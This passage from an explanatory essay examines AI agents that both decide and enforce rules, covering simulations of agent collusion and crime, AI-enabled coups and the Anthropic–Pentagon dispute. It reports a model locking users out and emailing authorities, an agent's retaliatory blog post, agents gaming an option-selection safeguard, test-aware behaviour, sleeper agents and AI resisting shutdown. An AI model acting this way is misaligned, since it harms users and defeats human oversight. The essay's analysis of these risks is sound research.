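Growing costs gave the most reliable results, ranking first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing false accusers worked best against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the reporting system, scoring 6.83 in the chatbot setting. But in the same setting it did worse than chance against the agents trained on bad advice, and a platform seldom knows in advance which kind of agent it will face.

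The simulations did not let new agents join. In a real marketplace, an agent with a reputation of 0.03 could relaunch under another name and start again at 0.67, the problem Idowu and colleagues describe. Reputation scores also protect agents only from one another. The platform still makes the rules, judges the reports and removes agents, and none of these versions would stop it from doing so unfairly.

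### Fines on agents that collude

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond to penalties by simulating two firms that each decided how much of two products to make. Such firms can collude without communicating if each gradually leaves one product to the other.

Some runs had no rules against collusion. In others, the firms' instructions banned it. In the rest, a separate program monitored the firms' output and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based these penalties on almost the same condition that the kettle seller faced, with the profit from colluding as the gain.

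| Condition (90 runs each) | Runs with severe collusion | Average collusion rating, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50% | 3.1 |
| Written ban | 44% | 3.0 |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | 1.8 |

Penalties reduced the rating for all six combinations of models, including pairs from different companies. The written ban had little effect overall, and when both firms used GPT-5 Mini, the rating was higher with the ban than without it. The program imposed 427 fines but only 12 suspensions, so the firms adapted and few were shut out.

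The rating may exaggerate how much competition improved. It measures how far each firm specialized and how concentrated each product's market became. The program looked for the same patterns when it decided whom to fine, so a firm could have learned to avoid them while holding back output in other ways. The firms' total profit fell by 16%, as it would with more competition, but the fines may account for part of the drop.

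In every round, the firms also received a notice with their current status and advice on how to recover. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of this advice from the effect of losing money.

The program itself nearly had combined control, since it detected violations, judged them and took the money without anyone else acting. But it could not change its own rules during a run, and the firms could read those rules.

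### An agent that penalties did not stop

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) had much less success with penalties. They simulated a town of ten agents running the same Grok model. The agents could work, talk, vote, punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. Any victim or witness could report a crime. In five runs, reports led to penalties only sometimes, at rates taken from Australian crime statistics. In five others, a signed record of every action proved each accurate report.

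The agents committed 272 crimes in these ten runs, which each lasted two simulated days. One agent, called Anchor, committed 233 of them and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

Anchor had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. The penalty took away things that Anchor had little reason to protect, given its goal. But the colluding firms had instructions to make a profit, which the fines reduced. In the compliance condition, *L* therefore has to be a loss measured against the agent's own goal, and the punisher may not know that goal.

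The penalties may also have been too small. The researchers estimated that an offender gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 points if proof was certain and 34 if it was not. Even an agent that cared only about influence would therefore have gained by offending. To remove that gain, victims and witnesses would have had to report at least 38% of crimes, with every report proven.

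The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain, which suggests that some agents respond to the risk of punishment. But when proof was certain, every agent's instructions also included the statement that a reported crime "is always proven", and that statement alone may have caused the difference. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation, *Law in Silico*, in which agents chose crime less often when they perceived the punishment as more severe.

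Offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. This looks like retaliation, which Teo did not find, perhaps because the agents in that study could not see who had punished them. However, victims filed some of the reports, so Anchor may just have kept attacking the same agents.

### When the judge belongs to one side

In another experiment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organizations and let one organization run the town. It blocked crimes, kept the only record and judged every report. When it did this honestly, no crimes occurred in five runs.

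The researchers then programmed the host to cheat. It let its own agents commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints about them, and accepted all 55 false reports against innocent agents, whom it punished. Because the cheating was programmed, the experiment shows how much harm a host in this position can do, but not whether a model would choose to do it.

The other two organizations' agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, even though none had succeeded. They didn't try to retaliate or propose removing the host's agents. The runs may have been too short for resistance to develop, but these agents did little to correct a dishonest judge on their own.

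When each organization checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. Two of the three researchers designed the record-keeping protocol, so they had a stake in this result, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data.

### Agents that enforced without being asked

In all these experiments, the researchers gave the agents a penalty to use. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had found penalties on its own. The finding is in the section on "high-agency behavior" in the model's system card, a document in which a company describes how it tested a model. The software developer Willison quotes the central passage.

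The model frequently took drastic action in test scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, it had access to a command line, and its instructions included something like "take initiative". Its actions included "locking users out of systems" and sending mass e-mails to journalists and law enforcement.

The lockouts come much closer to combined control than the e-mails, which a police officer can investigate or ignore. When the model locks a user out, it alone has decided what counts as wrongdoing, judged the evidence and imposed the penalty.

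The instructions had invited the model to act boldly, which partly prompted its behavior. Anthropic advised users to be careful with such instructions in situations that could look ethically questionable. The tests are good evidence that a vague invitation can lead to sanctions that nobody specified, but weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary use, where users rarely combine obvious crimes with that kind of instruction. The company's later system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports low rates of undesirable behavior overall but doesn't single out lockouts.

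Even a very accurate model would make many mistakes if it locked people out on suspicion. Suppose it works on a million tasks, 100 of which involve serious fraud. If it detects 90 of those and wrongly flags one in every thousand honest users, it would lock out 90 guilty users and about 1,000 innocent ones. An investigator who reviewed each case first could prevent most of those errors, but only if the model reported suspected fraud instead of locking users out itself.

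In February 2026, outside any test, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to speed up code in matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal under a policy that required human contributors, according to Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him.

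404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post, in which the agent claimed that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping. The Decoder reports that the agent had researched his background before publishing the post. Shambaugh called the post a "hit piece".

The rejection and the attack are well documented, but it is less certain that software alone decided to retaliate, because a person could have told the agent to write the post. Willison concluded that the account was running on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents, and was acting fairly autonomously. 404 Media more cautiously called it an "alleged AI agent" and pointed out that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

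Whoever decided on the post, this was not combined control. Shambaugh applied the rule and could close the proposal, while the agent could not add its code to matplotlib. Its post could hurt him only if readers believed it. But an agent can write such a post in minutes for almost nothing, so it could attack everyone who turns it down. A volunteer who expected an attack might accept a mediocre change to avoid it, which would give the agent some influence over decisions that were not its to make.

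### A model that ends an abusive conversation

Anthropic also studied Claude Opus 4 ending conversations with simulated users, as part of its assessment of the model's welfare. This ability is a hard case for the definition of combined control. A model that can end chats with abusive users would detect a user's conduct, judge whether it was being abused and close the chat without anyone else having to act.

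It is debatable whether a model that ends chats over insults has made a rule for anyone. A model that simply stops answering is much like the woman with a spam filter on her own laptop, who demands nothing of the senders. If the model first warns the user to stop or lose the conversation, it makes a demand and threatens a penalty. Users who learn from experience that insults end chats will understand the rule without a warning.

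The size of the loss matters more in practice. If the user can open a new chat immediately, leaving the old one means perhaps five minutes of retyping. Starting over is then almost as good as staying, so the threat can deter only conduct that is worth very little to the user. With a warning, the arrangement fits the definition, but it gives the model hardly any power.

The same ability could do serious harm elsewhere. A benefits agency might give people 30 days to contest a $5,000 debt and let them do it only by chatting with a model. If a claimant swears at the model on the last evening and the model ends the conversation, the debt becomes final. The model is then both the complainant and the judge, which is what Madison objected to.

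Whether a model can be harmed by abuse is relevant to whether it should be able to end a chat, but not to whether the claimant has suffered a sanction. The agency could protect both the model and the claimant by transferring the claimant to a member of staff and extending the deadline whenever the model ends a chat. Since the agency can also switch off the model's ability to end chats, the agency holds combined control in this example and exercises it partly through the model.

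## Enforcement that no longer needs people: the argument for lasting entrenchment

Michigan's unemployment agency switched off its automatic fraud findings after staff told the director that the software was accusing too many people. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could replace such staff throughout a government, along with its soldiers. Whoever controlled the AI could then enforce any decision without anyone else's cooperation, and could use that power to stop others from taking it away.

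The argument has five premises:

1. Rulers depend on many people to carry out their orders.
2. Some of those people refuse or delay, and this limits what rulers can do.
3. AI systems can replace those people, including the ones who use force.
4. The AI systems will carry out the decisions of whoever controls them, so control over decisions brings control over enforcement.
5. Whoever has both kinds of control can use them to disable courts, elections, protests and the other remaining ways of correcting it.

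If all five are true, the result is entrenchment. Some researchers add that it could last indefinitely, a condition often called "lock-in".

### How a small group could replace its supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, sets out much of this argument. Even a dictator now needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Davidson and his coauthors think AI could end that dependence in three ways if it outperforms the best human experts at skills such as strategic planning, weapons design and hacking.

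In the first, a head of state could openly staff the army or the civil service with AI systems loyal to one person. In one scenario, officials rush to buy robot soldiers because a rival country is arming. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. This causes no harm until the head of state gives an illegal order, when the robots are already armed.

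AI systems could also be secretly loyal. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to later generations, some of which would eventually run military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them. Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover or design weapons.

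A coup leader today has to keep his allies satisfied. With enough loyal AI, he could replace them too.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published in 2026, applies the argument to governments that nobody is trying to overthrow. Large bureaucracies are slow, and officials can delay an order they consider unlawful. Cheap AI would remove much of this delay. It could also search surveillance data for grounds to prosecute a leader's opponents on a scale human investigators could not.

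Kolt starts from law instead of coups, arguing that AI agents may eventually decide which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. That would give great power to the companies that build the agents or to authoritarian governments that use them. If people lost control of the agents, the agents could direct enforcement unpredictably.

### Rule by a few people or by the AI itself

Kolt's last possibility is a different argument with a similar conclusion. In one version, a small group rules through obedient AI. In the other, a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, holds power. The two versions need slightly different premises.

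| Premise | A small group rules through AI | A misaligned AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| People carry out orders, and some refuse | Needed | Needed, and people can also refuse to keep the AI running |
| AI can replace them | Needed for enforcement, while the group can still hire or threaten people to do other work | Needed for enforcement, and eventually for power supply, chips and repairs, unless people keep working for the AI |
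| AI obeys whoever controls it | Needed, even for illegal orders | Not needed, but the AI systems have to share a goal and act on it together |
| Combined control can disable correction | Needed | Needed, including the ability to prevent shutdown and retraining |

Making AI more obedient therefore reduces the risk that it will seize power for itself, but increases the risk that it will help its operator do so. The second danger can also lead to the first. Davidson and his coauthors point out that coup leaders might rely on AI that only pretends to be loyal, and then lose power to it.

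In a third possibility, people lose power without anyone seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper of that name. Kolt quotes the paper on the risk that the legal system becomes incomprehensible to humans. Each transfer of work to AI may be sensible on its own, as it was for the marketplace whose price-setting staff left once a program did their job. Kolt's own example is the "constitution" that guides the behavior of Anthropic's model Claude, which lists five employees and "several Claude models" as its authors. The models helped write their own rules because the company invited them to, not because they schemed to do so. An agent that influences the rules it has to follow could still make them more lenient, and people who no longer understood the rules would have trouble noticing.

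### How often people refuse

Forethought cites South Korea, where several military commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse. But other soldiers obeyed and entered the parliament building after the president declared martial law.

Civilian officials have often gone along with unlawful policies. Australia's government continued Robodebt for years after its own lawyers warned that the method might be illegal. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every US agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes agencies starting to comply the same day and internal State Department instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Six months later, the court held that the president's order was unlawful retaliation.

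Some agencies in the lawsuit took only interim measures or none, perhaps out of caution or because they had little Anthropic software to remove. Canceling a software contract also troubles the conscience much less than shooting at a crowd, so the episode is weak evidence of how officials would respond to an extreme order. The episode does show that an order can take effect across a government long before a court rules on it.

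Even rare refusals can stop a coup. Suppose a coup needs all ten of its commanders to obey, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 35%. Now suppose ten copies of one AI model replace them, each also with a 90% chance of obeying. Given the same order and the same information, the copies will tend to make the same choice, so the ruler's chance of getting all ten to obey rises to close to 90%.

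Kolt gives a reason to expect this outside the army too. Agents that draft laws and agents that judge cases may all run on a few leading models, so one model's quirks would spread through many institutions. This uniformity could also protect people, because a model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them in every institution that used it.

### How long rulers will need people

Software has already replaced some enforcers who worked at desks, such as Michigan's fraud investigators. Replacing people who use physical force requires much more.

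Forethought does not expect computing power to be the obstacle. If AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each working around the clock. Its report cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run, including the purchase price spread over time, and that mass production could reduce this to less than $1. At $18, a force of 10,000 robots running continuously would cost about $1.6 billion a year. At $1, it would cost about $88 million, which many governments and some individuals could afford. But according to the report, robots still need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks.

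A ruler with cheap robots would still depend on people to repair them, generate their electricity and manufacture their chips, often in another country. A few hundred technicians could stop a robot army.

A few hundred people are also easier to control than a few hundred thousand. A ruler who could spend $1 billion a year on loyalty could give 100,000 soldiers $10,000 each, or 500 technicians $2 million each. He could watch the technicians more closely. If robots could guard a power station before they could run it, he could also use them to force the staff to stay at work.

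The order in which AI replaces jobs therefore matters a lot. Davidson and his coauthors think many of the necessary capabilities might arrive at about the same time, because AI that improves AI software and hardware would speed up everything else. If they are wrong and robots lag behind software by ten years, workers would keep some leverage during that decade, and legislatures would have time to restrict the use of robots before a ruler could rely on them. A misaligned AI that people were trying to shut down would be especially vulnerable in that period, unless it could use payment or deception to get enough of them to keep it running.

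### AI that refuses illegal orders

Designers can influence the obedience premise more directly than the others. Davidson and his coauthors don't expect AI to be blindly loyal by default. They expect pressure to make it follow laws and ethical norms, particularly in the military, where buyers will examine it closely. But they worry that leaders will push for loyalty instead and have the authority to get it.

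Under a proposal called "law-following AI", developers would train government systems to obey both their instructions and the law. Such a system could be a better safeguard than a human official because nobody could influence it by threatening a family or offering a promotion.

Kolt distinguishes two ways to get an AI to follow the law. One is to threaten it with penalties such as shutdown. The other is to give it what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called an "internal point of view", so that it treats the law as a standard for its own conduct whether or not anyone would punish it. Only the second would be much use against a ruler with combined control, because the ruler decides which penalties the AI faces. An AI that obeyed the law only to avoid shutdown would break it if the ruler threatened to shut it down for refusing.

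It is hard to tell which kind of AI a developer has built. Models often recognize when someone is testing them and behave differently, and a very capable one might avoid obvious violations while committing others that people can't detect.

The AI would also have to judge what is legal. Forethought lists several unanswered questions, including which laws should count and how an AI should decide whether an action would probably break one. Suppose an AI administrator at the Treasury had received the order to remove Anthropic's software in February 2026. In August, one federal court found the order unlawful, but in September another upheld a closely related action under a different law. An AI that refused only when it was certain an order was illegal would have removed the software, but one that refused every doubtful order would make government unworkable.

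A narrower rule would only forbid the AI from helping anyone undermine the constitutional order. It would cover a command to arrest the legislature but not the Treasury case. Forethought warns that even this would be hard to assess, since people who stage coups usually claim to be defending the constitution.

Even an AI that understood the law perfectly would have to follow it as it changed. If a ruler could get a legislature to legalize mass detention, a law-following AI would carry it out. The protection therefore lasts only while those who make and interpret the law remain independent of those who command the enforcers. Kolt adds that AI already helps to draft laws and judicial opinions, so an AI could end up following rules that other AI systems wrote.

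No developer has to make legal compliance the top priority. Kolt notes that it isn't among the "hard constraints" in Claude's constitution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that every AI model could in principle have a constitution that begins with the same section, which would override the rest. Kolt suggests this section could require compliance with the law.

### What happened when a supplier refused

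If soldiers and officials can no longer refuse, perhaps the companies that supply the AI can. Anthropic tried refusing in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that the lawmakers who wrote surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do.

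On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. The president then banned its products from federal agencies, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed in early March and took effect immediately, and Anthropic had thirty days to appeal.

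This was combined control over a supplier, because the Pentagon set the terms, decided that Anthropic had departed from them and imposed the penalty without needing a court to act first.

Anthropic had far less power over the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company's restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the terms. It also could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it. Its leverage came from models it had not yet delivered, since the military could get a newer Claude only as a complete replacement model.

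Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27, 2026, holding that the government had punished the company for its speech. The government had first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but it largely abandoned that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized the government in the press. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, so the ruling protects a supplier from retaliation but does not make the government accept the supplier's conditions.

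On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold the parallel designation and rejected the retaliation claim. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

The legal dispute was largely about motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read the law as covering what a company does, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at saboteurs. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic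 in the case, but its article quotes both the majority and the dissent.

The majority's concern need not conflict with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not shut Claude down, because a model can refuse a request without anyone at the company doing anything. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. The concern therefore applies best to refusals that developers build into a model, and law-following AI depends on such refusals. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so it might still accept a model that refused only illegal orders. The hard part would be agreeing on who decides what is illegal.

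Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If being a black box is enough to make a model a supply risk, a government could apply the label to almost any AI company that resisted it.

### Whether a supplier should have a veto

Relying on companies is open to a serious democratic objection, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. If Anthropic had been able to monitor the military's use of Claude and switch it off when the military broke the rules,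 the company would have had combined control over part of the military.

Suppliers are also an unreliable check, because a government can go to another company if one refuses, much as a commander can call on another soldier. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon at about the time the government cut ties with Anthropic, according to a news report that the court describes.

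Still, a good supplier is hard to replace. The government allowed up to six months to phase out Claude. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his senior officials wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, after Anthropic announced a more capable model called Mythos, White House officials discussed working with the company on it. A supplier seems to have more leverage the further ahead it is of its competitors.

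The government can also cut off a supplier's products quickly. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government's letter cited national security without giving specific details, though there may have been good reasons for the order.

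Courts can protect suppliers, but they hesitate in wartime. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation during the case, citing an active military conflict and calling the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Commanders will also have the best case for putting more force under AI control in wartime.

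Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not announced a decision by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely that day because the same court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

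### Closing off the ways to correct it

The last premise is that a ruler with combined control could disable whatever correction remains. Kolt describes one way this could happen. AI agents could find and penalize nearly every violation, which would end civil disobedience as a way to resist unjust laws. People who wanted to challenge a law in court might also face penalties before a judge heard them. For example, a system that froze a woman's bank account when she announced a banned protest would leave her unable to pay a lawyer to contest the ban.

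This assumes that nobody stops the ruler while he is still building the system. Forethought points out that takeovers usually require secrecy, because too many people would oppose them. AI enforcers could make secrecy harder to keep, since they automatically create records of what they do and often write out their reasoning. These records help only if someone outside the ruler's control can read them.

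Rival AI systems within a country offer some protection, but less than their number suggests. Suppose an army uses robots from three companies, and each company's model has an independent 10% chance of obeying an illegal order. The chance that all three obey is 0.1%, far below the 10% for an army with one supplier. But the chance that at least one obeys rises to 27%. Davidson and his coauthors note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. Even if the other robots refused the order, someone would still have to command them to stop the coup.

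Foreign governments could shelter opponents and apply economic pressure, although North Korea's government has survived decades of hostility from richer countries. Forethought raises the possibility that rapid AI progress could let one country dominate all others, and that a coup there might then lead to control of the whole world. Dominating other countries would require a much larger lead in AI than a coup at home would.

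Lock-in also requires the regime to survive for a very long time. Dictatorships often end because the ruler dies, his heirs disagree or his officials stop believing in him. AI could remove some of these causes. A ruler could leave instructions to AI systems, which don't age and could check their copies against the original to keep their goals from drifting. Even with fixed goals, the regime could still be brought down by a rival, a technical failure or its own AI, and it would learn of its errors late if it punished everyone who reported a mistake.

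Small risks add up over long periods. A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the annual risk would have to fall to about 0.07%. No one has evidence that AI could make a government that stable, so the claim that entrenchment could be permanent is much more speculative than the claim that it could happen. But even with a 1% annual risk, the regime would have a 74% chance of lasting thirty years, which is most of an adult's working life.

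## Ways to separate deciding from enforcing, and what they cost

The danger of entrenchment is a reason to split deciding from enforcing, but operators combine the two for practical reasons, mainly speed. Suppose a thief takes over a seller's account and sends customers 50 scam messages a minute. A program that can freeze the account by itself stops the thief almost at once. If it has to wait 20 minutes for a reviewer, the thief sends another 1,000 messages.

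Automation is also cheaper and more consistent. A reviewer who earns $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on each case costs $5 a case, so a marketplace that removes 100,000 listings a month would pay $500,000 for human approval. Two reviewers may also treat identical kettles differently, while a program applies the same price ceiling to both. (It applies a mistaken ceiling just as consistently.)

In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, an undated article in the computing magazine CACM, the engineer Rahul Chandel argues that AI systems should interpret and enforce changing policies themselves, without a human in between, and adjust their enforcement to the level of risk. Chandel's team ran a platform that delivered two million messages a second in 47 markets, and every new algorithm had to wait weeks for legal review. Chandel reports that self-enforcing systems have processed billions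 in value more reliably than manual review, but gives no figures to support this.

One reader objected that governance requires a separation of powers, which is lost when the rules sit inside the system they are meant to restrain. Chandel then restated the proposal more narrowly. People would write the rules, and software would enforce them in routine matters such as fraud alerts but would halt anything high-stakes and refer it to a person.

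The narrower version is much easier to defend, because people still make the decision and software imposes only the routine sanctions. But it works only if the software can't adjust its own thresholds, as the original article proposed. A program that can lower the fraud score at which it freezes accounts from 90 to 70 is making rules, even if people set the original threshold.

### Five remedies

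An operator can require a person to approve each sanction before it takes effect. This weakens the correction loop, because the reviewer can catch errors that nobody would have appealed. If she works for the operator, the operator still has combined control, but she may prevent many mistakes. Review delays sanctions and costs $5 a case. The operator can reduce the total delay and cost by requiring approval only for sanctions that impose losses above a certain size.

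A separate adjudicator is a stronger check because the operator can't overrule her. She can make an unreasonable ceiling unenforceable, as in the kettle example. To weaken the correction loop as well, she has to examine cases in which the accused never replied, which were common in Michigan.

American law has moved toward this separation in some cases. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes the *Jarkesy* ruling as part of a wider Supreme Court effort to give power to institutions that outsiders can understand. But Caputo also warns that procedural safeguards accumulate. The US government recently took three years and had to process 700,000 comments to change one number in an air-quality standard. A marketplace that held a hearing for every dispute, even one over a $34 kettle, would soon stop enforcing its price ceiling.

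Limiting the size and speed of sanctions makes it less dangerous for one system to both decide and enforce. A cap on size weakens the exit loop, since a seller who can lose only one listing for a week has little reason to abandon a rival site. A cap on speed gives people time to notice a fault. Suppose a bad update makes 30% of removals wrong. If the program may remove only 200 listings a day and a reviewer checks 20 of them at random, she has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one error on the first day. Without the cap, the program might remove 50,000 listings before she finishes checking her sample. Fraudsters can exploit such a cap by opening thousands of accounts at once, so the program should alert someone who can raise the cap when it reaches the limit.

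Reversible sanctions make mistakes cheaper, and a short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the chance that an account is fraudulent, *F* the loss that immediate action would prevent, and *W* the loss to an honest owner if the action is a mistake. Acting before anyone reviews the case does more good than harm, on average, when:

*q* > *W* / (*F* + *W*)

Suppose that acting at once against a fraudulent account prevents $2,000 of fraud. If a one-day freeze costs an honest seller $150, the program should freeze any account with more than a 7% chance of being fraudulent. If permanent closure costs her $20,000, the program should close an account only when that chance is above 91%. The need for speed is therefore a much stronger argument for automatic freezes than for automatic closures.

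A seller under a freeze also keeps her business and her records, so she is better able to appeal or move elsewhere. This weakens the correction loop and the exit loop, especially if the freeze expires unless a person renews it. But returning the money doesn't always undo the loss. Someone whose wages an agency seized by mistake may lose her apartment before the refund arrives.

When enforcers profit from the penalties they impose, a different remedy is to send the penalty income to a general treasury. The enforcer then needs another source of funding, and may neglect offenses that are expensive to pursue. This remedy also doesn't address gains that aren't fines, such as the extra sales a marketplace's own shop makes when the marketplace demotes a competitor.

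None of the five remedies breaks the data loop. To break it, the operator also has to check people at random, including those with clean records.

### Dividing power among AI agents

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes building the separation into the software that AI agents run on. Agents make the rules, software carries them out and humans judge violations. The design is for agents that belong to different people and work together online, where no single owner can set the terms.

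Suppose 50 agents are translating product manuals, and some want a rule that each manual be translated within two days. Five agents have to sponsor the proposal. The agents debate it and rank it against the alternatives in a vote that requires 60% turnout. Software then checks the winning proposal against basic rules that humans wrote and agents can't change, and turns it into a smart contract that anyone can read.

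In Ruan and Zhang's scheme, every agent has a registered human owner who puts down a deposit. If an agent breaks the rules, a panel of at least five people can confiscate part of the deposit, lower the agent's reputation or freeze the agent. As long as registration is reliable, the owner gains nothing by relaunching a punished agent under a new name. The condition for deterrence is nearly the same as the kettle seller's. With a $500 deposit, a 50% chance of detection and confiscation of 80%, the expected loss is $200, so the threat deters any cheating that would gain less than $200.

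The separation has gaps. Monitoring software can freeze an agent that departs from its usual behavior before any human has judged the case. The human panel can both order sanctions and amend the constitution, so the judges can change the rules they apply, which was Montesquieu's worry. Confiscated deposits help pay for governance rewards, insurance and transaction costs. With the default settings, the treasury would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so whoever runs it has a reason to welcome more confiscations.

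When Ruan and Zhang published the design in April 2026, they had run only small pilots with five agents. Their main experiment, with 200 agents, was still in progress. It uses a fixed program in place of the human judges, so even good results would show little about how carefully real people would judge.

A month earlier, Ruan (2026) had proposed a broader contract-based separation of powers in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*. One set of contracts fixes what an agent may do on a task. The agent then works inside protected hardware that records its actions, and a separate branch verifies the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. An agent could prepare a transaction to confiscate a supplier's deposit but could not complete it. This check comes before the transaction is completed, whereas AgentCity's human panel judges a case after an automatic freeze, so Ruan's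 design should prevent more wrongful losses.

Ruan gives evidence of the problem, but not that the design solves it. In one simulated economy that Ruan cites, 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises. Ruan demonstrates the design only on paper, in a case study about settling payments across borders. Ruan also works for the NetX Foundation, which has a commercial interest in the design because it relies on the foundation's own digital token.

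### Who chooses the options

An agent can control a decision that it has no formal power to make. Suppose a manager must approve every penalty. The agent offers her a choice between closing an account and suspending it for 90 days, without mentioning that she could issue a warning instead. She picks the suspension, believing it is the lenient option.

In *Towards Selection as Power*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) of the bank Grupo Santander propose taking the power to select options away from the agent. A simple program with no goals of its own lists many options. The agent scores them and writes reasons for and against each one, but can't add or remove any. A second program discards options that score too low or that another option beats on every measure, then picks the shortlist by a weighted lottery. A final check blocks options that lack reasons on either side and shuffles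 the order. The system fixes the lottery's random numbers in advance but hides them until the agent has finished scoring, so the agent can't tailor its scores to them.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested the design on 15 tasks in fraud detection, payment monitoring and business reviews. They attacked it in five ways, with all the safeguards on and with some removed or tightened.

| What the agent tried | Average success rate across all settings |
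|---|---|
| Exaggerating the scores of a favored option | 83% |
| Scoring every option just above the cutoff | 75% |
| Varying its scores to exploit the lottery | 34% |
| Slanting the written reasons | 30% |
| Influencing the order of the options | 0% |

With all the normal safeguards on, 45% of attacks succeeded. In two of the twelve settings with reported results, the rules were so strict that the system blocked everything, including harmless options. Those two settings account for all of the 17% of cases in which exaggerated scores failed, so exaggerating scores apparently worked whenever the system produced any output.

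Removing the rule that the shortlist must contain different kinds of options raised the overall success rate to 57%. Showing the agent the random numbers in advance left it at 45%, though there were too few runs to conclude much from small differences. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz conclude that an agent can no longer guarantee its preferred outcome but can still make it more likely. Whoever writes the list-making program and sets the cutoffs also gains power. If the same operator also imposes the penalties, it still has control over both deciding and enforcing, even though the agent has less influence.

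### One judge and four enforcers

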